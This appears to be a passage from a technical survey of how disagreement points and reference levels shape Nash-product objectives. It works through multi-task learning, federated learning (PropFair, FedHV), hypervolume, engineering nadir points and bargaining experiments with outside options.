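Ban and Ji later reported 57.9% for their method FairGrad under the same training settings. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) lists 73.9% for Nash-MTL and 58.1% for DB-MTL, both measured against a different set of single-property models.

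Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a larger revision in *NTKMTL*. They found that the shared code cut the learning rate too quickly, so models stopped improving before training ended. They halved the batch size, made the learning rate fall more slowly and retrained every method, including the single-property models.

| Method | Score with the original settings | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
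| Sum of losses | 177.6% | 179.8% |
| Sum of log losses | 77.8% | 39.7% |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| FairGrad | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| NTKMTL-SR (Qin and colleagues' own method) | not available | 30.7% |

Nash-MTL's errors fell on all 11 properties, but its score got worse because the single-property models improved even more. Much of the gap between Nash-MTL and the sum of log losses comes from one property, a measure of how far a molecule's electrons spread out. Nash-MTL's error on it is about five times the single-property model's, and this adds 38 points to the average. Across the other ten properties, the two methods add 35 and 33 points. The sum of log losses does better on the molecules' energies, and Nash-MTL does better on four other properties, including the dipole moment.

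Nash-MTL no longer leads this benchmark, but these results provide little evidence about whether zero is a good disagreement point. They compare whole training methods, and none of the comparisons changes the disagreement point of a Nash product.

### Has anyone varied the zero?

Most later methods kept the disagreement point at zero. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) does so, and gives each task a weight p_i to favor one main task over the helper tasks trained alongside it. This changes the equation to GᵀGα = p/α. In the example with gradients of lengths 1 and 10, a weight of 0.9 on task 1 and 0.1 on task 2 changes the update from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.95, 0.32). The method adjusts the weights during training according to how well the main task does on unseen data. *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (2024), in which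 the parties are groups in the data, also uses zero.

*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares zero with another disagreement point, the result of ordinary averaging. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each input to only a few of them. Some designs also merge the experts' parameters into a shared base expert. The paper treats each expert as a party whose "gradient" is the difference between its parameters and the base expert's, and solves GᵀGα = 1/α to decide how the base expert should move. A disagreement point of zero means that the base expert stays where it is if the experts don't reach an agreement.

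They report differences of about 0.04 percentage points with no consistent winner, and conclude that the choice of fallback hardly matters. That describes their results for DeepSeek-MoE (16 billion parameters), but not all their results for Qwen1.5-MoE (14 billion). The table shows the two largest gaps for Qwen1.5-MoE, both with the same method of assigning inputs to experts.

| Test | Earlier averaging method | Nash product from zero | Nash product from the average |
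|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), after fine-tuning | 61.74 | 62.10 | 61.67 |
| ARC (school science), before fine-tuning | 50.83 | 50.95 | 51.23 |

Zero does better by 0.43 points in the first row and worse by 0.28 in the second. In both rows, the choice of baseline makes a bigger difference than switching from the averaging method to the Nash product with a baseline of zero. These differences are all small, and the tables don't show the spread across repeated runs, so some or all of them may be noise.

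Theory also suggests that this would be a mild test. If averaging gives an update similar to the Nash one, its utilities lie close to the straight line from zero to the solution, and moving the baseline along that line doesn't change the solution. A baseline that favored some experts over others would be a harder test. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, which replaces zero with the losses from a competitive first phase, doesn't compare its baseline with zero or its results with Nash-MTL's.

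### Scales without a natural zero

Suppose two people must choose between two options, and their utilities are (1, 9) for the first option and (4, 4) for the second. With zero as the disagreement point, the Nash products are 9 and 16, so the second option wins. Adding 10 to the first person's utility for both options doesn't change either person's preferences, even over gambles, but the products become 11 × 9 = 99 and 14 × 4 = 56, so the first option wins.

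Adding 10 to the first person's numbers reverses the choice, but any amount above 1.4 would do the same. At 1.4, the two options tie.

When a designer uses survey ratings, the result can also depend on where the scale puts zero. A scale from 1 to 7 and a scale from −3 to 3 can record the same answers, but their products can rank options differently, and the logarithm of a negative rating is undefined. The designer has to work out what each person would have without the decision, then subtract that person's rating of it from their other ratings.

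*Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) recommends a stricter rule that allows multiplying utilities by a constant but not adding one. In its example, a person values a bike at 8 and a book at 2. Adding 1,000 to each gives 1,008 and 1,002, so the bike no longer looks four times as good. But the essay adds the constant to every item, so someone who trades one item for three gains an extra 2,000. Nash's theory adds the constant once to each whole outcome, including disagreement, so it cancels when the disagreement utility is subtracted. The ban on adding constants is needed only if the disagreement point is left at zero.

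Nash-MTL avoids the problem because its utilities are changes in loss. Adding 5 to a task's loss doesn't alter its gradient, so the update stays the same. Minimizing the sum of log losses weights each task's gradient by 1 divided by its loss, so adding 5 does change the update. A designer who wants a Nash product of the losses themselves can't use zero as the disagreement point, because no model can improve on a loss of zero, and has to choose a worse loss instead.

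### When somebody has to get nothing

A real zero causes a different problem when at least one party must receive it. If three people share two indivisible goods, at least one person gets nothing, so the product is zero however the goods are divided. Giving the goods to two people therefore scores the same as giving both to one person or throwing them away.

Caragiannis and colleagues, in a 2016 paper on indivisible goods, break the tie in two steps. The rule finds a largest group of people who can all receive something of value at the same time, and then maximizes the product within that group. Suppose the three people value the goods as follows:

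| Person | Car | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

Any two of them can both receive something, so every pair is a largest group. For A and B, the best division gives A the car and B the bicycle, with a product of 60. The best product is 50 for A and C and 40 for B and C. The product can rank divisions within a fixed group, but using it to choose whom to leave out makes the choice depend on units. Doubling all of C's numbers raises the product for A and C to 100, above the 60 for A and B, even though C's preferences are the same.

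Caragiannis and colleagues studied dividing indivisible goods when each person's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. They proved that if everyone can get something they value, then in any allocation that maximizes the product of values measured from zero, nobody prefers another person's bundle once one suitable item is removed from it.

Zeros are harder to avoid in public decisions, where one choice affects everybody. Suppose project X is worth 10 to each of nine people and nothing to a tenth, while project Y is worth 1 to all ten. The product is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so the tenth person in effect has a veto. Fain, Munagala and Shah, in their 2018 work on public goods, use a smooth version that maximizes

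sum of log(ℓ + u_i)

where ℓ is a positive constant. The formula is the ordinary Nash product with every baseline at −ℓ. With ℓ = 1, X scores 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion, and Y scores 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The veto disappears long before ℓ reaches 1, because X wins whenever ℓ is more than about one billionth.

The choice of ℓ also brings back the problem of units. With ℓ = 1, the product for the car and the bicycle is largest when A gets the car and B the bicycle, at 11 × 7 × 1 = 77, against 66 if C gets the bicycle. If C's utilities are multiplied by ten and ℓ stays at 1, the product is largest when C gets the bicycle, at 561. Smoothing therefore needs utilities on a common scale. A very large ℓ also makes the rule behave like a plain sum.

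Programmers sometimes smooth the gains because the logarithm is undefined at zero or below. The optimizer in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* replaces each gain with a smoothed value that is always positive. At the setting used in its experiments, this turns a gain of 0 into 0.14 and a gain of 0.2 into 0.26, and leaves gains above 0.5 almost unchanged. The final losses in its main experiment averaged between about 0.16 and 0.81 at the best learning rate, so adding nearly 0.14 to the gain of a task that has barely improved on its baseline isn't negligible.

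## Worst acceptable levels in machine learning and engineering optimization

A loss has a best value, usually zero, but often no worst one. The cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimize, for example, keeps growing as a model gives less probability to the right answer. Anyone who wants to multiply improvements in loss therefore has to name a reference level, a loss that counts as the worst acceptable result. If f_i is party i's loss and r_i is its reference level, the gain is r_i − f_i, and the objective becomes

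maximize the product of (r_i − f_i) over all parties i, subject to f_i < r_i for every i

This is the Nash product with utility u_i = −f_i and baseline d_i = −r_i. Raising a party's reference level r_i lowers its baseline, which gives that party less weight. Researchers in several fields arrived at this formula separately, and they choose r_i in different ways.

### PropFair and its constant M

Federated learning trains one model across many clients, such as hospitals or phones, that do not share their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server averages the copies. The standard method, FedAvg, minimizes the average loss, which can be low even when the model works badly for one client.

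Zhang and colleagues designed PropFair to replace this average with a Nash product. It minimizes

−(sum of p_i × log(M − f_i))

where p_i is client i's share of all the data and M is a constant, the same for every client. The shares act as bargaining weights, so at equal losses a client with more data counts for more.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to use accuracy on unseen data as the utility, but training cannot optimize it directly, so they used the loss. They considered two formulas that need no M. Minimizing the sum of log f_i favors unequal losses. For example, losses of 1/3 and 2/3 multiply to 2/9, while losses of 1/2 and 1/2 multiply to 1/4, so minimizing the sum selects the unequal pair even though both pairs have the same average. Maximizing the same sum would reward higher losses. Maximizing the product of the gains, M − f_i, avoids both problems. For any M of at least 1, the equal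 pair has the larger product, and lowering anyone's loss always raises the product.

The subtraction creates a new difficulty, because the logarithm is undefined once a loss reaches M, and its slope becomes very steep just before that. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Huberization, takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber. It replaces the logarithm with a straight line once the gain falls below a small threshold ε:

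- log(M − f) when f is at most M − ε
- log ε − (f − M + ε)/ε when f is larger

The line continues the logarithm at the slope it had at the threshold. A client's weight therefore rises with its loss f as 1/(M − f) until it reaches 1/ε, then stays constant. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.2, which caps the weight at 5.

In their experiments, however, they also multiplied the learning rate by ε/M whenever a batch's loss exceeded M − ε. Together with the line's slope of 1/ε, this gives the batch a weight of 1/M, the same as a batch with zero loss. At M = 2, a batch with a loss of 1.7 has a weight of 3.3, and one with a loss of 1.9 has a weight of only 0.5. This keeps training stable, but it removes a client's extra weight just when its results become unacceptable.

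The patch matters most at the start of training. A model that guesses evenly among 100 classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 4.6, so with M = 2 every client's loss starts far above the reference level. Training therefore starts as ordinary averaging, and the Nash product applies only as losses fall below 1.8.

### What M changes

Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data and losses of 0.5 and 1.5.

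| M | Gains of the two clients | How much more the worse-off client counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 times |
| 5 | 4.5 and 3.5 | 1.29 times |
| 100 | 99.5 and 98.5 | 1.01 times |

These weights can decide which model the objective prefers. Suppose another model gives the two clients losses of 0.9 and 1.2, which raises the average loss from 1.0 to 1.05. At M = 2, the product of gains is 0.88 for this model and 0.75 for the original, so PropFair prefers the new model, which has a higher average loss but helps the worse-off client. At M = 5, the products are 15.58 and 15.75, so PropFair prefers the original. The preference switches at M = 3.3. For very large M, PropFair behaves like FedAvg.

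Using one M for every client also assumes that a given loss is equally bad for each of them. If some of a client's data is mislabeled, its loss may be high under any model, yet PropFair treats the client as badly served and gives extra weight to any small improvement still possible.

### How Zhang and colleagues chose M

They tested PropFair on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with 10 or 20 clients whose data differed. They tried M = 2, 3, 4 and 5, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The best value was 5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on the other three datasets. They advise starting with a large M, such as 10, and lowering it gradually to improve performance.

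The table compares PropFair with FedAvg. Each cell gives the average accuracy across clients, then the accuracy for the worst-off 10% of clients, in percent.

| Dataset | M | FedAvg | PropFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 63.6 / 53.5 | 64.8 / 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 29.9 / 25.3 | 31.8 / 28.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 2 | 16.1 / 11.8 | 18.0 / 13.5 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 50.5 / 48.3 | 52.3 / 49.8 |

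PropFair beat FedAvg on both measures for every dataset, but on Shakespeare, a method that minimizes the worst client's loss did slightly better than PropFair on both. The worst-off clients' gains were largest on CIFAR-10, where M = 5 keeps the clients' weights close together, so the reweighting may not explain the whole improvement.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only at the best value of M, so their results don't show how much a poor choice would reduce accuracy. All four best values also lie at an end of the range they tried, so values outside it might have done better.

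The chosen values of M also don't look like worst acceptable losses. A natural candidate for that level is the loss of a model that gives every class equal probability, which is 2.3 for CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 4.6 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 5.3 for TinyImageNet (200 classes). This loss rises with the number of classes, but the best M was highest for CIFAR-10, which has the fewest. In practice, M trades off average performance against the performance of the worst-off client, and Zhang and colleagues set it by trial.

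On CIFAR-10, switching from PropFair's model to one trained with any of four other methods lowered clients' accuracy by between 1.3% and 13% on average, which is consistent with proportional fairness. But this test measures accuracy from a baseline of zero, while PropFair's training objective measures how far each client's loss falls below M, so a model can be proportionally fair by one measure and not the other.

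### The hypervolume of a single solution

Researchers in multi-objective optimization reached the same product through geometry. They often use the hypervolume to score a set of solutions that trade off several objectives. The designer picks a reference point with one poor value for each objective. Each solution then covers a box containing every outcome that is worse than the solution but better than the reference point on all objectives. The hypervolume is the total volume the boxes cover.

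The hypervolume of a single solution is the product of the differences r_1 − f_1, r_2 − f_2 and so on, where f_i is its loss on objective i and r_i is the reference value. It is therefore a Nash product with the reference point as the disagreement point. With losses of 0.5 and 1.5 and a reference value of 2 for each, the hypervolume is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as PropFair's product at M = 2.

Hypervolume matches the Nash product for a single solution but not for several, because their boxes can overlap. The solutions (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) cover 0.75 each but only 1.25 together. A third solution at (1, 1) covers an area of 1 but adds just 0.25 to the other two. Unlike a Nash product, the hypervolume of a set is therefore higher when its solutions offer different trade-offs. *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this property to train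 a generative model whose samples complement one another, by maximizing the expected hypervolume of several samples drawn together. The paper lists the reference point and scaling for every task, since they determine which volumes count.

In *Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks*, Miranda and Von Zuben (2016) applied the single-solution version to ordinary training, with the training examples as the parties and the network as the one solution. Each example's weight is 1/(r − f), where f is its loss and r is the reference level. If r is far above all the losses, the weights are almost equal and training minimizes the mean loss. If r is just above the largest loss, nearly all the weight goes to that example and training approaches minimizing the maximum loss. They proved bounds relating hypervolume maximization to mean-loss minimization,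 with a single hyperparameter controlling how similar the two are. Their method cut the test error by 20% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Training examples have no claim to fair treatment, so the reference level is chosen purely for accuracy.

### References that move during training

A fixed reference level loses its effect as the losses fall. If the reference level r is 2 and two losses have fallen to 0.05 and 0.15, their weights differ by only about 5%, although one loss is three times the other. A designer can prevent this by lowering r during training as the losses fall.

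Albuquerque and colleagues did so in 2019 for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Their generator faces several discriminators at once, and each one's verdict gives it a separate loss. At every step, they set the reference level for all the losses to

η = δ × (the largest current loss)

where δ is slightly above 1. *HMAMP* (2024) uses the same kind of slack factor to design antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill microbes. It trains the generator to minimize the negative logarithm of the hypervolume, partly because an alternative that combines the gradients directly costs too much for large networks.

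With δ = 1.1 and losses of 0.5 and 1.5, setting η to δ times the largest loss gives η = 1.65. The gains are then 1.15 and 0.15, so the larger loss gets 7.7 times as much weight as the smaller one. If both losses fall to a tenth of their size, so does η, and the ratio stays at 7.7. Under this rule, no loss can get more than δ/(δ − 1) times as much weight as another, which is 11 times at δ = 1.1.

The drawback is that the reference level no longer defines what is acceptable. If every loss gets worse, the reference gets worse too, and the weights don't change. Like Nash-MTL, whose baseline moves after each update, the method maximizes a product of gains at each step but no fixed product over the whole of training.

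### FedHV's calibrated references

*FedHV* (Dehghanpour, Azimi-Abarghouyi and Brinton, 2026) applies the hypervolume to federated learning with several tasks. In one benchmark, a model has to recognize both the object in a photo and a handwritten digit laid over it. The parties are the tasks rather than the clients, which hold the data. In each round, clients train on one weighted loss and report their loss on every task. From these reports, the server computes the next round's weights, which are proportional to 1/(r_i − f_i), a rule the paper credits to Miranda and Von Zuben.

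Each task's reference level is the highest loss reported for that task over 20 preliminary rounds with equal weights, plus a margin of 0.15. For a benchmark of face photos, the losses come from three such runs and the margin is 0.30. The references are then frozen and the model is restarted before the real training.

For the tasks with ten classes, the references are between 2.45 and 2.47. Without the margin, they are between 2.30 and 2.32, almost exactly the loss of a model guessing among ten classes. The calibration in effect measured an untrained model, so each gain is roughly the improvement from training. This gives the reference a clearer meaning than PropFair's M.

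The margin still needs care because a task's gain is little more than the margin when training starts, so the margin largely determines the early weights. A fixed margin also makes the method sensitive to units. If one task's loss is multiplied by 10, calibration raises its reference to match, but the margin stays at 0.15. Close to the reference, that task then has ten times the influence on the model that it had before. Once the loss has fallen by 1 in its original units, its influence is only about 13% greater. Setting the margin as a percentage of the calibration loss would remove this sensitivity.

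A reference calibrated on one setting can leave little margin in another. Dehghanpour and colleagues used the same reference for both settings with photos and digits, and calibrated it on the one where clients' data were more alike. In the other setting, the smallest gain during training fell to 0.028, and a task with that gain counts about 35 times as much as a task with a gain of 1. Their convergence proof requires every gain to stay above a fixed positive level, and they say that calibration doesn't guarantee this.

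The reference level limits how badly any task can do. With two tasks and losses that can't be negative, neither gain (the reference level minus the loss) can exceed the reference level, here about 2.45. If the product of the gains is 2, each gain must be at least 2/2.45, or about 0.82, so neither loss can be above about 1.63. This limit on the losses does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

FedHV was compared with equal weights and two adaptive methods that balance the tasks' gradients or updates. It had the highest accuracy on the weakest task in four of six settings. In the two settings that combined photos and digits, its accuracy on the photo task was 53.0% and 57.6%, against 52.0% and 56.2% for the next-best method. But equal weights gave a lower average test loss in five of the six settings. In the photo-and-digit setting where clients' data differed most, FedHV also had a lower Nash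 product on test data than the other two adaptive methods, despite its higher photo accuracy. The product was about 1.99 for FedHV, measured from its own reference, against 2.36 and 2.11 for the others.

Dehghanpour and colleagues caution against calling the method bargaining. They say that it doesn't find a classical Nash bargaining solution and describe its objective as a "reference-dependent Nash-welfare surrogate". The losses that a neural network can reach generally don't form a convex set, which is also true when PropFair trains neural networks. Their proof shows only that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the maximum. They also warn that balance among tasks doesn't guarantee fairness to clients or demographic groups. They tested only the two margins, on different benchmarks, and leave the effect of the margin to future work.

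### Nadir points in engineering design

Engineers often choose among designs with conflicting objectives, such as cost, weight and noise. Their baseline is commonly the nadir point, which lists the worst value of each objective among the designs on the frontier. It makes objectives with different units comparable, and engineers don't have to name an acceptable level.

The nadir point is hard to find. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, study problems in which testing a design means running a computationally demanding simulation. To find the nadir point, the search has to explore designs that are excellent on a few objectives and terrible on the rest, which are the designs an engineer looking for a balanced compromise cares least about. With ten objectives, a few hundred simulations can't give an accurate picture of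 the frontier. The search can also get stuck among designs that score well on some objectives but aren't on the frontier.

The pseudo-nadir point is a substitute that takes less computation. The engineer finds the best design for each objective separately, then takes the worst value of each objective among those designs. With two objectives, this gives the true nadir point. With three or more, it is too low when a design elsewhere on the frontier is worse still on some objective. It can be too high when several designs tie for best on one objective and the search returns one that another design beats.

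The difference can change the choice of design. In this example, lower is better on every objective, and all six designs are on the frontier.

| Design | Cost, weight, noise | Product from pseudo-nadir (6, 6, 6) | Product from nadir (6, 10, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6, 0, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6, 6, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1, 10, 1 | ruled out | 0 |
| E | 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 24 |
| F | 2, 7, 2 | ruled out | 48 |

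A, B and C are the best designs for cost, weight and noise, and none of them weighs more than 6. The pseudo-nadir point therefore rules out D and F as too heavy, and E wins. The true nadir point includes D's weight of 10, so F is no longer ruled out and wins instead.

The example also shows that when the true nadir point is the disagreement point, removing an option that the rule didn't select can change the selection. D's own product is zero, but removing D lowers the worst weight on the frontier to 7. F's gain in weight is then zero, and E is selected with a product of 12. Nash's independence axiom rules out such a change when the disagreement point is fixed, but it doesn't apply when the disagreement point is computed from the options.

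Product objectives used the nadir point before federated learning existed. Zhang and colleagues note that PropFair resembles a 1995 method by Lootsma, Athan and Papalambros, which maximizes a weighted product of the distances between each objective and its reference level. The "nadir point" in that method is the pseudo-nadir point described here. It has a separate value for each objective, whereas PropFair uses one M for all of them.

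Binois and colleagues discuss alternative disagreement points for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which measures gains from that point just as the Nash product does. One option is to treat the objectives as competing players in a game and use the equilibrium as the baseline. This requires dividing the design variables among the objectives, so that one controls, say, the shape and another the material. Some problems have no natural division, and an arbitrary one can affect the result in unpredictable ways.

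Another option is to replace each objective value with its rank among the possible designs. With both the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the Nash product, taking the logarithm of an objective can change the chosen design even though it leaves the order of the designs intact. Ranking avoids this problem because a logarithm doesn't change the ranks. But ranks depend on which designs count as possible and how densely the engineer samples them, so describing the same designs with different variables can change the answer.

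The simplest alternative is to ask the user for an acceptance limit on each objective and use the limits as the disagreement point. No design has to match the limits exactly, as long as each limit is worse than the best achievable value of its objective. A tighter limit favors its objective. In the example, with cost and noise limits of 6, a weight limit between 4 and 8 selects E, one between 8 and about 15 selects F, and a looser one selects D. The engineer still has to choose a number, but the user can understand and dispute it. The user can also give limits for only some objectives and keep the nadir values for the others.

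## Guaranteed minimums: subtract them or impose them as limits

An acceptance limit protects one objective in a design. A guaranteed minimum protects a party: a data connection gets at least a certain rate, for example, however much traffic the others send. If m_i is party i's minimum, a designer can build it into a Nash product in two ways:

- subtract it: maximize the product of (u_i − m_i)
- impose it as a limit: maximize the product of u_i, subject to u_i ≥ m_i for every i

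Subtracting guaranteed minimums and imposing them as limits both ensure that the minimums are met, but the two methods divide what is left over differently. Suppose A and B share 100 units, and only A has a minimum.

| A's minimum | Subtracted (A / B) | Imposed as a limit (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 30 | 65 / 35 | 50 / 50 |
| 50 | 75 / 25 | 50 / 50 |
| 60 | 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 |
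| 90 | 95 / 5 | 90 / 10 |

If A and B divide 100 and A is guaranteed at least 30, subtracting that minimum leaves a surplus of 70, so each party gains 35 and A ends up with 65. Imposing the minimum as a limit has no effect, because an equal split already gives A more than 30. A limit of 60 would rule out an equal split. The product x(100 − x) falls as A's share x rises above 50, so the best allowed split would give A exactly 60.

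When the designer subtracts the minimum, each extra unit of it raises A's share by half a unit. When the designer imposes it as a limit, it has no effect on A's share up to 50, and each unit beyond that raises the share by a full unit. With more parties, the limit gives everyone the same amount, except that a party whose minimum is higher than that amount gets exactly its minimum. If three parties share 120 units and one has a minimum of 60, subtracting gives 80, 20 and 20, and the limit gives 60, 30 and 30.

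The limit version still has a disagreement point, here zero. In general, it maximizes the product of (u_i − d_i) subject to u_i ≥ m_i, so the designer has to supply both d_i and m_i for each party.

### The outside option principle

The economic argument for a limit is that an option to leave matters only when it beats the deal on offer. Economists call this the outside option principle. Suppose B offers A 50 units. If A could get only 30 elsewhere, A would lose 20 units by leaving, so B has no reason to take a threat to leave seriously. If A could get 60 elsewhere, A would refuse 50, and B would have to offer 60 but no more.

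A model in which two people take turns to make offers gives the same result. Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. One person proposes how to divide a pie.
2. The other accepts, leaves with an outside option, or rejects the offer and makes the next proposal.
3. After each rejection, the pie shrinks to a fraction δ of its size.

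If nobody wants to leave, the responder accepts any offer at least as good as being the proposer in the next round. A proposer who keeps a share x must give the responder δx, so 1 − x = δx and x = 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 53% and the responder 47%, and the split approaches 50/50 as δ approaches 1. Giving the responder the option to leave with 30% of the pie doesn't change the split, because the responder would never use it. If that option is worth 60%, the proposer has to offer 60%.

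A fallback that arrives by chance has a different effect. Vohra and Ray, two economists whose own result appears below, credit Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) with showing that the traditional Nash solution can arise when there is some probability that the talks end and leave each person with their outside option. Suppose the 100 units don't shrink, but each rejection carries a 1% chance that talks collapse, leaving A with 30 and B with nothing. Let x be what A gets when proposing and y what A gets when responding. Each responder must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting:

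- A responds: y = 0.99x + 0.01 × 30
- B responds: 100 − x = 0.99 × (100 − y)

The solution is x = 65.2 and y = 64.8, almost exactly the 65 that comes from subtracting 30. A collapse would hurt B more than A, so B concedes more to avoid the risk.

A fallback's effect on a bargain therefore depends on how the party would come to receive it. A fallback that the party gets by choosing to leave acts as a limit, while one that it gets when talks break down by accident should be subtracted inside the product. This doesn't settle how to treat a minimum that a network promises to a connection, because the connection receives it without leaving or suffering a breakdown. The designer has to decide whether the minimum is an entitlement, received in addition to an equal share of the rest, or a safety net for connections that would otherwise get too little.

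Designers do sometimes subtract an option that a user can get only by leaving. *Multi-objective Electric Vehicle Charging Strategies at Energy Hubs with Justice-informed Profit Distribution* (2026) uses Nash bargaining to set what drivers pay at a charging hub. Each driver's baseline is the cost of charging at a different station, and the hub's baseline is serving nobody. Suppose a single driver would pay €15 elsewhere and the hub spends €5 to supply the charge. Subtracting both baselines sets the price at €10. If the designer instead uses the other station's price only as a limit, the hub's price is capped at €15. A driver who values the charge at €40 would then pay €15, because an equal split of the gains from charging would set the price at €22.50, above the cap. Subtracting therefore saves this driver €5, which a designer might want for fairness even if real bargaining would not produce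 it.

### Laboratory tests

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticized economists for naively using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in a Nash product. They compared this method, called split-the-difference, with deal-me-out, which predicts that an outside option has no effect unless the bargainer would actually take it. In their experiment, deal-me-out performed well compared with split-the-difference.

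Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, found less support for game theory. Their data largely refuted its predictions, partly because players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. Behavior still tended to differ more where the predictions differed more.

In 2021 and 2022, Brekke and colleagues repeated the 1989 test on students in Oslo, with more extreme outside options. Pairs divided a pie of 80 units, and both the pie and the options shrank by 10% after each rejection. Each participant had an option worth 20 or 60. In one version the computer assigned it at random, and in the other participants earned it through a decoding task. Only a responder could leave and take their option, and the proposer then got nothing.

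The table gives the responder's average share of the pie when the game ended. The predictions use only the responder's option, since the proposer could not leave at that point.

| Options (responder / proposer) | Observed, random options | Observed, earned options | Prediction if subtracted | Prediction if a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 | 48% | 47% | 62.5% | 47% |
| 20 / 60 | 52% | 42% | 62.5% | 47% |
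| 60 / 20 | 70% | 70% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 60 / 60 | 75% | 71% | 87.5% | 75% |

The limit predicts every row better. The second row is still a puzzle, because a proposer with an option of 60 could use it one round later, after receiving a counteroffer. Under the model, this should reduce the share of a responder with an option of 20 to 25% of the pie, far below what responders got.

Responders also left more often than theory predicts. They took their option in 26% of matches when options were random and 41% when options were earned, although leaving destroyed part of the pie. Leaving with 60 gives them exactly 75%, so these exits move the averages towards the limit's prediction, but the results were similar when Brekke and colleagues excluded those games.

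Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, studied fallbacks that players receive if they fail to agree. The 210 participants, almost all students in Paris and Tokyo, ran virtual chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes of free chat to divide 150 hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. The farms differed in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily they were taxed, and how many hens each farmer would get without a deal.

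Equal money payoffs were the most common agreement. Averaged over all agreements, deal-me-out came closest to the data. It picks the split nearest to equality that leaves nobody below their fallback. The egalitarian solution came second, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fit poorly. Subtraction alone doesn't explain their poor fit, since the egalitarian solution also subtracts the fallback. Participants also cared about how much money the other person made, so they rejected scale invariance, an axiom that both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions satisfy.

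In five of the twelve bargaining situations, an equal split gave one farmer less than their fallback, yet a significant fraction of pairs agreed to it. Such agreements were rare when the farmer would have had to give up 62% or more of the fallback. Even treating the fallback as a limit therefore only approximates how people bargain.

### When a group can walk away

A designer who imposes a fallback as a limit has to say what a payoff of zero means. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) distinguish what each party gets if nothing happens from what it can get by going off alone. If the two payoffs are equal, the fallback is a single number, and scale invariance requires the designer to subtract it.

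The example with a minimum of 30 for A shows why. Imposing the minimum as a limit gives a 50/50 split when A's utility is the number of units it receives. If the designer adds 100 to A's whole utility scale, including the minimum, but still measures A's gain from zero, the product becomes (x + 100)(100 − x). This falls as x rises from 0, so A gets only its minimum of 30 units.

With three or more parties, groups can also leave together. Suppose A, B and C share 120 units and each gets nothing alone. An equal split gives 40 each. If A and B could get 90 as a pair, they would refuse their combined 80. One response is to choose the outcome with the largest Nash product among those no group would abandon, which gives 45, 45 and 30. If the pair could get only 70, the equal split would not change.

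Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, prove that only one extension of the Nash solution satisfies their axioms. It subtracts each party's individual disagreement payoff and uses what groups could get only as a limit. Most of the axioms adapt Nash's own. The new one, the expansion axiom, applies when the rule chooses between two outcomes that no group would abandon. There must be some set of factors above 1, one for each party, that can multiply the payoffs in both outcomes without changing the rule's choice while the groups' options stay the same.

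Their example shows how this excludes subtraction. Parties 1 and 2 can leave together and get 6 units, all of which go to one of them. The two feasible outcomes are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). Consider a rule that subtracts from each party an average of what it could get in various groups, which is 1 for parties 1 and 2 and 0 for party 3. The products are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4, so the rule selects both outcomes. Doubling every payoff gives 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the rule then selects only the second, which violates the axiom.

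Vohra and Ray call the axiom natural and weak, but the proof depends heavily on it. A designer who sees no reason to accept it can subtract some measure of what groups could get, but would still need a rule, such as the averaging rule, for turning a group's total into a number for each member.

Their result also bears on fairness. Some writers treat split-the-difference as a moral principle, under which people should set aside what each could get alone and divide the rest. Vohra and Ray instead suggest a "pragmatic ethic" that moves total payoffs as close to equality as possible without causing any group to leave. They also note that in applied work on bargaining between firms, some economists subtract outside options and others impose them as limits.

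### Minimum rates in networks

Network engineers usually subtract. In the system that Yaïche and colleagues designed, each connection has a minimum rate m_i and a peak rate, and the network chooses the rates x_i that

maximize the sum of log(x_i − m_i)

subject to those minimum and peak rates and to the capacity of every link. The solution has a simple form. Each link has a price that reflects how scarce its capacity is, and connection i receives

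x_i = m_i + 1/(sum of the prices of the links on its route)

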